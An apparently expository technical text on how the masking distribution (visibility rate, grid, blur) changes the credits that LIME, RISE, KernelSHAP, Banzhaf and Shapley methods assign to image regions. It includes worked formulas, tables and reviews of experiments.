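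Two kinds of score cover much of what can happen between regions.

Suppose the score is 1 if all k regions are visible and 0 otherwise, so f = z₁z₂…zₖ. Showing region 1 changes the score only if the other k − 1 regions are already visible, which happens with probability p^(k−1). Each region therefore gets credit p^(k−1).

If any one of k regions is enough for the classifier, the score is 1 unless all k are hidden. Showing a region changes the score only if the other k − 1 are hidden, so each region gets credit (1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the probability that a region is shown.

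| Credit of each region | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 needed | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All of 3 needed | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| All of 5 needed | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Either of 2 suffices | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Any of 3 suffices | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Any of 5 suffices | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |

The first formula explains the halving in Garreau and Mardaoui's shape-detector result because, with a black fill, the detector's score for a bright shape spread over k superpixels is an all-needed score at p = 1/2. Their appendix also covers a mean-colour fill. If a superpixel is bright on average but dark in the part inside the shape, the detector responds only when that superpixel is hidden, so the superpixel gets negative credit.

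The second formula applies to the two zebras, whose score is 0.1 + 0.8 × (A or B). Each zebra gets a credit of 0.8(1 − p), which is 0.4 with fair coins (p = 0.5) and 0.08 at p = 0.9. Occlusion corresponds to the limit as p approaches 1, where the credit is zero.

At p = 1/2, the two kinds of score give the same credits, so a LIME map that gives three regions 0.25 each can't show whether the classifier needs all three or whether any one is enough. Fitting the surrogate again at a different value of p would distinguish the two cases.

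Every score, however complicated, is a sum of all-needed terms. For each set T of regions there is one weight a(T), and the score of a mask is the sum of the weights of all sets that the mask shows completely. "B or C", for example, is B + C − BC. Marichal and Mathonet show that the credit of region j at rate p is

the sum, over all sets T that contain j, of a(T) × p^(|T|−1)

where |T| is the number of regions in T. An additive score has only single-region terms, so its credits don't depend on p. Pairs make the credit a straight line in p, and larger sets make it curve.

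Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the same expansion for masked image classifiers in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They prove that averaging a classifier's output over random masks with visibility rate λ multiplies the weight of each term by λ^|T|, where |T| is the number of regions the term needs. At a rate of one half, a term that needs five regions keeps 1/32 of its weight. At low visibility rates, the average therefore mostly reflects what regions do alone or in small groups.

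### A ranking that flips

Let the score be

f = 0.4A + 0.6 × (B or C)

where A might be a dog's collar and B and C its two ears, either of which is enough. Over the masks that show B, the mean score is 0.4p + 0.6. Over those that hide B, it is 0.4p + 0.6p, because C has to supply the ear. The difference is 0.6(1 − p), and C gets the same. A always adds 0.4.

The last column of the table shows B's credit under a different classifier, f = 0.4A + 0.6 × (B and C), which adds the 0.6 only when both ears are visible.

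| Visibility rate p | A | B, either ear suffices | B, both ears needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

When either ear suffices, B ranks above A if p is below 1/3 and below A if p is above 1/3. When the classifier needs both ears, A ranks higher until p reaches 2/3, and B ranks higher after that. The order changes because p determines how much weight each mask gets. Three regions allow only eight masks, and their scores are the same at every p, so estimation error plays no part.

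Both rankings are valid answers to different questions. At p = 0.2, the other ear, C, is usually hidden, so B's credit mostly measures what B contributes without C. At p = 0.9, C is nearly always visible, so B's credit measures how much the classifier's score would drop if B were hidden. The ranking at p = 0.2 is therefore useful for learning what the classifier can recognise a dog by, and the ranking at p = 0.9 for learning what would happen if a passer-by blocked one ear.

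### Credit for regions the classifier ignores

With independent masks, a region that never affects the score gets exactly zero credit, but with hierarchical masks it can get nonzero credit. Suppose the classifier ignores region A and gives a score of 1 if regions B and C are both visible and 0 otherwise. If each mask has its own visibility rate P, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean of Pⁿ is 1/(n + 1).

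Take the difference of means first:

- A is visible in 1/2 of all masks, and A, B and C are all visible in 1/4, the mean of P³. Among masks that show A, the score therefore averages (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2.
- B and C are both visible in 1/3 of all masks, so they are visible without A in 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Among masks that hide A, the score averages (1/12)/(1/2) = 1/6.
- **A's credit is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3.**
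- Among masks that show B, the score averages (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Among those that hide B, it is always 0. **B's credit is 2/3.**

A gets half as much credit as B for doing nothing, because a visible A signals a mostly visible picture.

A regression that includes all three regions can correct for this. Let a be the coefficient of A, and b the coefficient of both B and C, which are symmetric. With least squares, the surrogate and the score have the same covariance with each region. Under a uniform rate, each region has variance 1/4 and each pair of regions has covariance 1/12.

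- The score's covariance with A is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/12. The surrogate's is a/4 + 2b/12. Setting them equal gives 3a + 2b = 1.
- The score's covariance with B is 1/3 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/6. The surrogate's is b/4 + (a + b)/12. Setting them equal gives a + 4b = 2.
- The solution is **a = 0 and b = 1/2**.

Any region the classifier ignores gets zero, as A does here, whatever the score. If the classifier needs all of k regions, the same equations give each of them 6/((k + 1)(k + 2)) and every other region zero. Every score is a sum of terms of this kind, so the zero for ignored regions holds in general. It also holds whenever the rate has a Beta distribution.

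It is not true of hierarchical masks in general. Suppose the rate is 0.5 or 0.9 at even odds, with the same score as before. The means of P, P² and P³ are 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427, so:

- each region has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and each pair has covariance 0.53 − 0.49 = 0.04;
- the score's covariance with A is 0.427 − 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.056, and its covariance with B is 0.53 − 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.159;
- the equations are 0.21a + 0.08b = 0.056 and 0.04a + 0.25b = 0.159;
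- the solution is **a ≈ 0.026 and b ≈ 0.632**.

B and C appear together with probability P², which is not linear in P, so a surrogate that used only B and C would predict slightly too low a score at the rate of 0.9 and slightly too high a score at 0.5. A is visible more often at the higher rate, so giving it a positive weight reduces the least-squares error. If either B or C were enough on its own, the curve would bend the other way and A would get a weight of −0.026, which a reader could mistake for evidence against the class.

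The amount is small for one region, and a lasso penalty above about 0.0075 would remove it, but it adds up in an image with many regions. If there are 100 regions and the classifier uses only B and C, each of the other 98 gets about 0.0018, for a total of 0.18, while B gets 0.61. A coloured map would show this as a faint tint over the whole background.

One remedy is to fit the surrogate to zⱼ − P instead of zⱼ, where P is the rate that produced the mask. These differences are uncorrelated between regions for any distribution of the rate, so a region the classifier ignores gets exactly zero credit. Any other region gets a weighted average of its credits at the individual rates, with each weight proportional to P(1 − P) times how often that rate occurs. In the example, B gets (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.9)/(0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.61. This remedy only requires recording the rate of each mask.

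### Credit that spreads to neighbours

Masks with large cells have the same effect, but the credit goes only to nearby regions. If the score depends on only one pixel, the difference of means gives any other pixel a share equal to its correlation with that pixel. With the sharp-edged 32-pixel cells described earlier, that share is 75 per cent for a pixel 8 places away in the same row, so the map shows a blob whose size comes from the mask generator. Regression gives the neighbours no credit in this case because the score is additive.

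Regression can also spread credit if the score isn't additive. Let A, B and C be neighbouring patches, and suppose the classifier again needs B and C and ignores A. Half the masks use a coarse grid, where the three patches share one cell, and the other half use a fine grid, where each patch has its own cell. Every cell is visible with probability p.

Any two patches then have a correlation of 1/2. Divided by p(1 − p), the score's covariance is 1/2 with A and 1/2 + p/2 with B. These are the differences of means. The regression equations are

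a + b = 1/2 and a/2 + 3b/2 = 1/2 + p/2

with the solution a = (1 − 2p)/4 and b = (1 + 2p)/4.

| Visibility rate p | A, difference of means | B, difference of means | A, regression | B, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.70 |

At p = 0.2, the patch that the classifier ignores gets almost half as much credit as the patches that matter, and at p = 0.9 it appears to count against the class. Using more masks would only make these figures more precise.

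The zero at p = 0.5 arises because a mask and its complement are equally likely. The product BC equals ½B + ½C − ¼ + (B − ½)(C − ½). Swapping visible and hidden everywhere changes the sign of A − ½ but leaves the last term the same. The two are therefore uncorrelated under this symmetry, and least squares leaves the last term out. The uniform random rate has the same symmetry, but the mixture of 0.5 and 0.9 does not. The symmetry protects scores built from single regions and pairs, but if the classifier needs three patches at once, coarse and fine masks can give credit to a fourth even at p = 0.5.

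### The surrogate as a projection

All these cases have the same geometric explanation. Each possible score function can be viewed as a point in a space where the squared distance between two functions is their mean squared difference over the masking distribution. Linear formulas form a flat surface in this space, and least squares finds the point on that surface closest to f, called the *projection* of f. Changing the masking distribution changes the distances, so a different formula may be closest. If f is linear, it already lies on the surface, and least squares returns it unchanged under any distribution that varies the regions independently enough to identify their coefficients.

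For independent masks, the *p-biased Fourier expansion* makes the projection explicit. For each set S of regions, it defines a building block:

φ_S(z) = the product, over the regions i in S, of (zᵢ − p)/√(p(1 − p))

The block for the empty set is 1. The product of two different blocks averages zero over the masks, and the square of any block averages one. Any score is a sum of blocks, and the coefficient f̂(S) of each block is simply the mean of f × φ_S. The best linear surrogate keeps the constant and the blocks for single regions and drops the rest, so that

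- the credit of region j is f̂({j})/√(p(1 − p)), and
- the surrogate's mean squared error is the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets of two or more regions.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove both statements in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* and give the corresponding solutions for ridge and the lasso. Their masks select training examples rather than image regions, and their score is the output of a network trained on those examples, but the mathematics is the same. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) also make the rate p part of the definition, since they define the best attribution scores as those with the smallest mean squared error at a stated p. They note that this definition also fits masks that switch off internal parts of a network.

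For the dog with the collar and two ears, the part of the expansion that concerns the ears is

B or C = 2p − p² + (1 − p)(B − p) + (1 − p)(C − p) − (B − p)(C − p)

Multiplying the factor 1 − p in front of the single ears by 0.6 gives the credit found above. The surrogate drops the last term, which accounts for 8 per cent of the variance of the whole score at p = 0.2, 21 per cent at p = 0.5 and 16 per cent at p = 0.9.

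A user needs the dropped terms to convert credits from one rate to another. When regions interact only in pairs, Marichal and Mathonet's conversion formula gives the new credit as the old credit plus the change in rate times the sum of the region's pair terms. Here B has one pair term, −0.6, so moving from p = 0.5 to 0.9 changes its credit from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0.06. The linear surrogate's coefficients don't include the −0.6. Two published maps made at different rates therefore cannot be compared unless the papers also report interactions or the score is close to additive.

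### Banzhaf and Shapley values

Game theorists studied the same averages decades before anyone used them to explain image classifiers. They originally wanted to measure how much power each voter has under a voting rule.

The **Banzhaf value** of a region is the average change in the score when the region becomes visible, with all 2^(d−1) ways to show or hide the other regions weighted equally. Showing each region independently with probability 1/2 makes every mask equally likely, so the Banzhaf value is the credit at p = 1/2. Liu and colleagues estimate this value with their paired masks. LIME's image code estimates very nearly the same value at its default settings, because the default kernel hardly changes the distribution of masks.

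The **Shapley value** starts from a picture with everything hidden and reveals the regions one at a time in random order. A region's value is the average change in the score at the moment it appears, taken over all d! orders. Written with sets, it is

(1/d) × the sum, over all sets S without j, of [f(S and j) − f(S)]/C(d − 1, |S|)

where C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out j.

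An equivalent definition connects this to the visibility rate. Give each region a random arrival time, uniform between 0 and 1. The order of arrival is then random, as the definition requires, and at time p each other region has already arrived with probability p, independently of the rest. The average change when region j appears at time p is its credit at rate p. Averaging over the arrival time gives

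**Shapley value of j = ∫₀¹ (credit of j at rate p) dp**

a formula that Kalai and Lifshitz (2025), in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*, attribute to Owen. For k regions that are all needed, the integral of p^(k−1) is 1/k, and the integral of (1 − p)^(k−1) for regions of which any one suffices is also 1/k.

All regions within a mask must share the same rate. If each region had its own rate, drawn uniformly and independently, it would be visible half the time, independently of the others. Marichal and Mathonet show that averaging over separate rates gives the Banzhaf value, while averaging over one shared rate gives the Shapley value.

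Averaging credits over all rates also differs from drawing a uniform rate for each mask and fitting one ordinary regression to the whole sample. That regression gives each of k needed regions a credit of 6/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which is the average of p^(k−1) with weights 6p(1 − p). Rates near one half count more because whether a region is kept varies most there. For two regions both methods give 1/2, but for three the regression gives 0.30, while averaging gives the Shapley value, 0.33. More generally, if the rate is drawn from Beta(a, b), the regression gives the average credit under Beta(a + 1, b + 1). As a and b approach zero, Beta(a + 1, b + 1) becomes uniform, which is consistent with KernelSHAP's masks being the limit of the Beta construction.

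The table compares five rules on three regions. Covert and colleagues show that a linear surrogate can produce the first and last rows if its weighting kernel keeps only masks that leave at most one region visible or hide at most one.

| Rule | All three needed | Any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Show one region alone (p near 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coins, Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Regression with a uniform random rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
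| Shapley | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hide one region, occlusion (p near 1) | 1 | 0 |

These differences can change how regions rank. If f = 0.22A + 0.78 × (B and C and D), the Banzhaf values are 0.22 for A and 0.195 for each of the others, so A comes first. The Shapley values are 0.22 for A and 0.26 for each of the others, so A comes last.

Kalai and Lifshitz describe a much wider gap. In their voting rule, the majority wins unless the margin is smaller than n^(2/3), where n is the number of voters. In that case one voter, the judge, decides alone. With 1,000 voters the threshold is 100, so the judge decides when between 451 and 549 vote yes. If every vote is a fair coin flip, this happens about 99.8 per cent of the time, so the judge's Banzhaf value is close to 1. The Shapley value averages over all probabilities p of a yes vote. The judge matters only when p is between roughly 0.45 and 0.55, so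 the judge's Shapley value is about 0.1.

A classifier is unlikely to behave exactly like this, but when a fair coin decides whether to hide each of many regions, a region that matters only in half-hidden pictures looks as though it always matters. Classifiers do behave oddly on half-hidden pictures, for example by predicting "maze" or "jigsaw puzzle".

### Whether any distribution is the right one

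The main argument for a privileged choice is Shapley's theorem. Only one rule for dividing credit satisfies four conditions:

- *Efficiency.* The credits add up to the score of the intact picture minus the score with everything hidden.
- *Symmetry.* Two regions that always have the same effect get the same credit.
- *Null player.* A region that never has an effect gets zero.
- *Additivity.* The credits for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate credits.

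Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary because it divides the whole score among the regions while still taking their interactions into account.

Efficiency has a short proof from the integral formula. Let F(p) be the mean score at rate p. Raising the rate slightly for every region changes F by the sum of the credits at that rate times the increase, so the credits add up to the slope of F. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives F(1) − F(0), the score of the intact picture minus that of the hidden one. The sum at a single rate can differ from this total. For the dog with the collar and two ears, the sum is 1.36 at p = 0.2, 1.00 at p = 0.5 and 0.52 at p = 0.9, although the score rises by 1 between the hidden picture and the intact one.

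The theorem determines which credits to use only for someone who wants all four conditions. Efficiency is mainly what rules out the alternatives, since the credits at any fixed rate already satisfy symmetry, null player and additivity. Covert and colleagues note that the Banzhaf value and the credits from hiding or showing one region at a time also satisfy these three.

Whether an explanation should be efficient depends on its purpose. Efficiency is useful for dividing a score among regions. It is less useful for predicting how the score changes when something covers part of the picture, because that prediction depends on the size of each effect rather than the total. The total is also partly a convention, since the score with everything hidden is the score of a black, grey or blurred rectangle, and a different fill changes the amount to be divided.

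The Banzhaf value satisfies a rival condition, *2-efficiency*. If the user merges two regions into one that is shown or hidden as a whole, the new region's credit is the sum of the two old ones. This seems attractive for images, where the division into regions is arbitrary, but it applies only to the merged pair. If three regions are all needed, the Banzhaf value gives each 1/4, and merging two of them produces a region with 1/2. The third region's credit then doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, because the other two now appear together half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The Shapley value gives each of the three regions 1/3 and the merged region 1/2, so the pair loses a quarter of its combined credit. Under either value, the map depends on how the user divides the image.

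Liu and colleagues call Banzhaf values more intuitive because they treat every subset equally, and cite evidence that they are more robust to noise. When there are many regions, weighting subsets equally puts nearly all the weight on pictures with about half their regions hidden. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to each possible number of visible regions. Both approaches are even-handed, and there is no reason in the classifier or the picture to prefer one over the other.

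Marichal and Mathonet hold that "There is no universal power or interaction index", and that the choice depends on the problem. The example of the ears supports this view. B gets little credit at a high keep rate, because C can replace it, and a lot at a low keep rate, because it works alone. Any single score for B has to blend these two facts about the classifier in some proportion. B's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 0.30, as they would be for a classifier that needs both ears.

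Plotting a region's credit against p separates the two facts. A falling line means that other regions can replace this one, and a rising line means that it relies on other regions. An additive effect produces a flat line. Two rates, such as 0.2 and 0.9, would be enough to distinguish the two dog classifiers, but using both requires a second set of masks.

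## Experiments that vary the masks

Credits on trained networks are estimated from a limited number of masks, which makes the predictions above hard to test. If a researcher changes the visibility rate or the grid and gets a different map, this may be because the new setting has a different estimand or because the two samples of masks differed by chance. Most experiments on mask settings date from 2021 to 2024, used convolutional networks and did not separate these two causes. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds vision transformers, models that match pictures with text, and weather models, but often doesn't separate the causes either.

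### Changed estimand or changed noise

Sampling noise is the variation between maps whose masks come from the same distribution. Two recent studies measured it in isolation. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models, compared maps from independent sets of masks. Their average correlation r rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. If the maps differ only by sampling noise, r/(1 − r) should grow in proportion to the number of masks. With 32 times as many masks, it should rise from 0.06/0.94 to about 2.04, which corresponds to r = 0.67, close to the measured 0.68.

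Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, adapted RISE to explain the distance between two embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models produce from pictures or captions. The standard deviation between their maps fell from 0.14 with 100 masks to 0.031 with 2,000. This matches the expected drop, since noise should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks and 0.14/√20 ≈ 0.031.

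A difference between estimands does not shrink in this way. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) similarly notes that some ways of choosing the data that replace absent features approximate different quantities, rather than the same quantity with different precision.

Repeated runs can separate the two causes. Let A and A′ be maps from independent sets of masks under one setting, B and B′ maps under another, and D the average squared distance between two maps. Then:

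- D(A, B) = squared distance between the estimands + noise of A + noise of B
- D(A, A′) = 2 × noise of A, and D(B, B′) = 2 × noise of B
- squared distance between the estimands = **D(A, B) − ½D(A, A′) − ½D(B, B′)**

If the three distances are 10, 6 and 8, the estimands account for 3 of the 10 and noise for the other 7. This calculation works for RISE because its maps average out to the estimand. It is approximate for least squares and unsafe for the lasso, whose bias can change with the sample size.

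A researcher can also add masks until the maps stop changing, or use every mask of a certain type, as occlusion does. Running each setting once cannot separate the causes. Neither can comparing quality scores at a single number of masks, because noise makes the scores worse. In Sakowicz's tests of RISE on photographs of single objects, increasing the number of masks from 100 to 4,000 alone lowered the deletion score from 0.125 to 0.091. This score is the average class probability as pixels are removed, starting with those given the most credit, so lower is better.

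### The visibility rate and redundant evidence

Whether RISE has converged depends heavily on how convergence is measured. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021), Brunke, Agrawal and George ran RISE on ResNet-50 three times per ImageNet photograph, with independent sets of up to 32,768 masks and the usual settings of a 7 × 7 grid and a visibility rate of 0.5. Only 389 of 1,000 pictures met their standard for convergence. They set the threshold at the peak of the histogram of distances between runs, so the count partly reflects that choice. Sakowicz compared RISE reruns on ResNet-50 with only 8,000 masks and found an average structural similarity of 0.9996, where 1 means identical.

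The explanation for one picture, which showed several goldfish, did not converge at a rate of 0.5. It did converge at 0.1, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. Brunke and colleagues suggest that when half the picture is visible, at least one fish nearly always remains, so the score is high for almost every mask.

The formula for redundant evidence supports this. Suppose an image contains eight fish, each in its own region, and the score is 1 if any fish is visible and 0 otherwise. The table shows how far a fish stands out from the background under RISE and how much credit it gets under least squares, with the approximate noise for 32,768 masks.

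| Visibility rate | RISE, fish minus background | RISE noise | Least-squares credit | Least-squares noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.013 | 0.48 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.0007 |

At a rate of 0.5, the RISE signal is smaller than its noise. Lowering the rate changes the quantity RISE estimates and makes the signal larger, so the map is more stable. Least squares could still find the fish at 0.5 because its constant term absorbs the high average score, whereas RISE multiplies that score by the uneven random masks.

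Brunke and colleagues also tried five visibility rates and four grid sizes on this picture. No map converged at a rate of 0.5 or above, and the maps that did converge differed between settings. They ran each setting three times, so noise is an unlikely explanation, and the differences are fairly good evidence that changing the settings changes the estimand. However, they compared the converged maps only by eye.

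Meijer and Bos found a clearer reversal when they compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". Rates of 0.01 to 0.1 highlighted the wheels, and rates of 0.2 to 0.9 highlighted the body of the car. They suggest that the model may take wheels for parts of a bicycle when little else is visible. The same pattern arises under a simple rule in which the match is 1 when the wheels are visible without the body and 0 otherwise. The wheels then get a credit of 1 − p and the body gets −p, so the wheels dominate at low rates and the body at high ones.

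This result comes from one picture, and the score is a distance rather than a class probability. The lowest rate, 0.01, also wastes many queries, because more than half of the masks on the 8 × 8 grid hide the whole picture.

Sakowicz's tests on two photographs agree with the goldfish result. The highest-credited pixel counts as accurate if it lies inside a box that a person drew around an object of the class. Changing the visibility rate changed this accuracy much more in the photograph with several such objects (standard deviation across rates 0.26) than in the one with a single object (0.05).

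Sakowicz also noticed that regions without relevant content looked increasingly important as the rate rose, and expected more masks to reduce this effect. If the masks are independent, much of the effect will remain however many are used. With unlimited masks, RISE gives region j the value m₁ and an irrelevant region the overall mean, so the gap between them is (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are again the mean scores with j visible and hidden. Even if the region's effect stays the same, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the gap to a ninth. This shrinkage comes from the quantity RISE estimates, and does not occur with least squares.

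A high rate can also lower the credit given to features that several classes share. In one of Sakowicz's maps for "bull mastiff", the dog's eyes and snout received the lowest credit at a high rate but not at a low one. Those features also raised the probabilities of "pug" and "Shih-Tzu", which left less probability for "bull mastiff".

### Grid size, cell shape and blur

Sakowicz ran RISE on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs, 4,000 masks and seven runs per setting, varying only the grid and the visibility rate. The blur at the edges of hidden cells always depends on the grid in RISE, so it changed too. The insertion test started from a blurred copy of each photograph, and higher scores are better.

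| Grid | Deletion, p = 0.25 | Deletion, p = 0.5 | Insertion, p = 0.25 | Insertion, p = 0.5 | Top pixel in box, p = 0.25 | Top pixel in box, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.112 | 0.126 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 77% | 71% |
| 5 × 5 | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 84% | 79% |
| 7 × 7 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.648 | 0.658 | 89% | 85% |
| 9 × 9 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.646 | 0.661 | 90% | 86% |

Finer grids mostly helped over this range. The lower rate was better for deletion and for the top pixel, and the higher rate was better for insertion on all but the coarsest grid, so no single rate was best even for one network.

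VRISE, Sakowicz's version of RISE with irregular polygons, changed the scores modestly when both methods used the same blur. Sakowicz tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 49 cells, a rate of 0.5 and three runs per image. On ResNet-50, with 8,000 masks, polygons improved deletion from 0.099 to 0.092 and insertion from 0.658 to 0.666, but the share of top pixels inside a box fell from 87.3 to 86.0 per cent. The pattern was the same on VGG16, an older convolutional network, with 4,000 masks.

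The smaller experiment on 200 photographs gives some idea of where these gains come from. For pictures with one object, the polygons' advantage in deletion shrank from 0.014 with 100 masks to 0.003 with 4,000, as expected if polygons mainly reduce the harm from noise. Their advantage in insertion grew from 0.003 to 0.008, which suggests that polygons change the quantity being estimated.

In Sakowicz's test of 2,352 combinations of settings on the two photographs, blur mattered more than shape. The visibility rate and the blur had the largest effects on average, ahead of the number of cells. One reason is that blurring a mask leaves part of each hidden cell dimly visible. When 50 pictures were dimmed to 40 per cent of their original brightness, the network still ranked the correct class first in 90 per cent of them. Stronger blur therefore acts somewhat like a higher visibility rate, even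 when the reported p is the same.

The position of the cell borders also affects the result. Using another goldfish photograph, Sakowicz drew a mesh with each fish in its own cell, then added a border through the fish with the most credit. A different fish then got the most credit. The rate was 0.125. At that rate, the formula for jointly needed evidence predicts that each half of a fish gets only 0.125 times the credit of the whole if the network needs both halves. RISE's random shifts and VRISE's use of many meshes both reduce this effect. VRISE needed about 100 meshes to match RISE.

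Much finer grids gave less encouraging results in a later audit of industrial inspection. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four networks to separate good from defective products in MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of object and material. They ran RISE with a visibility rate of 0.5 on 256 × 256-pixel pictures and measured deletion on three grids. ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer that processes the picture in local windows.

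| Network | 8 × 8 grid, 200 pictures | 16 × 16 grid, 50 pictures | 32 × 32 grid, 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.839 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.795 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.914 |

The score for ViT-Tiny rose by half between the first two grids, while the score for the ResNet hardly changed. Jia and colleagues conclude that the coarse default grid alone does not explain RISE's poor scores on these photographs. This conclusion is reasonable for the settings they tried, but the table does not show how a finer grid changes the estimand.

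The number of pictures changed along with the grid. All four networks scored worse at the step from 200 pictures to 50 and better at the next step, where the number stayed the same, so the choice of pictures may account for part of the pattern. Each network also had only one training run. Jia and colleagues report using 4,000 masks for the 8 × 8 grid and did not test other numbers. That is about 62 masks per cell on an 8 × 8 grid but only four on a 32 × 32 grid, and a smaller cell usually has a smaller effect to detect. Meijer and Bos also found that very fine grids gave noisy maps, and confirmed that more masks reduced the noise.

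The fill may also matter, though Jia and colleagues did not vary it in this test. ViT-Tiny's deletion score of 0.989 is an average over 20 steps that end with every pixel set to zero. The score could be that high only if the network still gave the predicted class an average probability above one half for the completely blank picture. If masked pictures also score close to 1 almost regardless of their content, RISE has the same difficulty as with the goldfish. The same RISE settings gave deletion scores of 0.09 to 0.13 on the audit's other data set, maps of defects on semiconductor wafers, where zero is the normal background value.

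### Mask sampling compared with the other choices

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, started from RISE and varied its parts separately. They tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They divided each photograph into about 49 regions, using either a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC superpixels, and always filled masked regions with ImageNet's mean colour. They left out RISE's random shifts because the other methods could not use them.

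Their score is the average class probability when pixels are hidden in ten steps from lowest credit to highest, minus the average when they are hidden from highest to lowest. Higher scores are better. The table gives the scores as percentages, averaged over networks and types of region, using two of the five rules for calculating credit.

| Masks | Number | Least squares | RISE average |
|---|---|---|---|
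| Hide one region at a time | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Show one region at a time | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Fair coins | 50 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Fair coins | 400 | 24.1 | 22.9 |
| Fair coins | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| Nearly full or nearly empty | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Nearly full or nearly empty | 400 | 15.6 | 15.0 |
| Nearly full or nearly empty | 4,000 or 8,000 | 18.2 | 17.8 |

The 6.8 is almost certainly noise. Least squares has 50 unknowns (49 regions and a constant) and only 50 masks, so it can fit the recorded scores almost exactly while producing unreliable coefficients. With 400 masks, it overtakes the RISE average.

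The first two rows each use every mask of their type, so they contain no sampling noise, and the difference between 13.3 and 14.9 comes from the estimand. Showing one region alone gives full credit to redundant evidence, while hiding one region gives it none. The result therefore fits the finding of Shitole and colleagues that many photographs contain redundant evidence, but supports it only weakly, because the experiment did not identify which pictures contained such evidence.

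The gap between fair-coin masks and nearly full or nearly empty ones also comes mostly from the estimand. For least squares, it was 8.5 points with 400 masks and still 7.6 with ten or twenty times as many. The nearly full or nearly empty masks imitate KernelSHAP's default order, which starts with the intact and blank pictures and then hides or shows one region, then two, and so on. With 49 regions, 2,452 masks have at most two regions hidden or at most two visible, so even 8,000 masks never get beyond three hidden or three visible. The evaluation includes many half-hidden pictures, which this order never reaches, so it may favour the fair-coin masks.

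Pihlgren and Främling stress segmentation and smoothing in their title, but the choice of masks had a larger effect in their own results. With the most masks, coin tosses were ahead by 5 to 11 points, depending on the credit rule. Leaving aside one rule that they tested only with single-region masks, the other choices mattered as follows:

- Replacing the grid with superpixels added 1.0 to 2.9 points.
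- Spreading credit smoothly across region borders, instead of giving each region one value, added 0.5 to 2.1 points.
- Switching between four credit rules changed the average by 0.9 to 1.4 points.
- Replacing RISE's bilinear smoothing with a Gaussian blur on the same grid changed it by at most 0.3 points.

One of the four credit rules was meant to be KernelSHAP, but the printed formula multiplies the scores and the mask entries by the kernel and leaves the constant term unweighted. That regression does not in general give Shapley values, so we can't conclude much about KernelSHAP itself from the small effect of the credit rule.

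### Stratified masks and the missing test

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) concerns the opposite problem, that coin tosses produce too few nearly full and nearly empty masks. For some pictures, the classifier's score is close to zero whenever half the picture is hidden, so LIME returns small, almost equal coefficients.

Their sampler is hierarchical. It uses the uniform random visibility rate described earlier, which makes every number of visible regions equally likely. The regression multiplies the usual weight of a mask with k of d regions visible by

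(d + 1) × C(d, k)/2ᵈ

This factor is the probability of size k under coin tosses divided by its probability under the new sampler, so it restores LIME's original estimand.

They tested ResNet-50 on 150 ImageNet photographs, with 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, 1,000 masks and ten runs per setting. Stratified masks produced a wider range of scores. The surrogates fitted to them had more varied coefficients and, on average, a higher R², the share of the variation in scores that the surrogate explains. For a photograph of a hyena, the averaged maps kept highlighting the same area as the number of superpixels changed, whereas LIME's became increasingly muddled.

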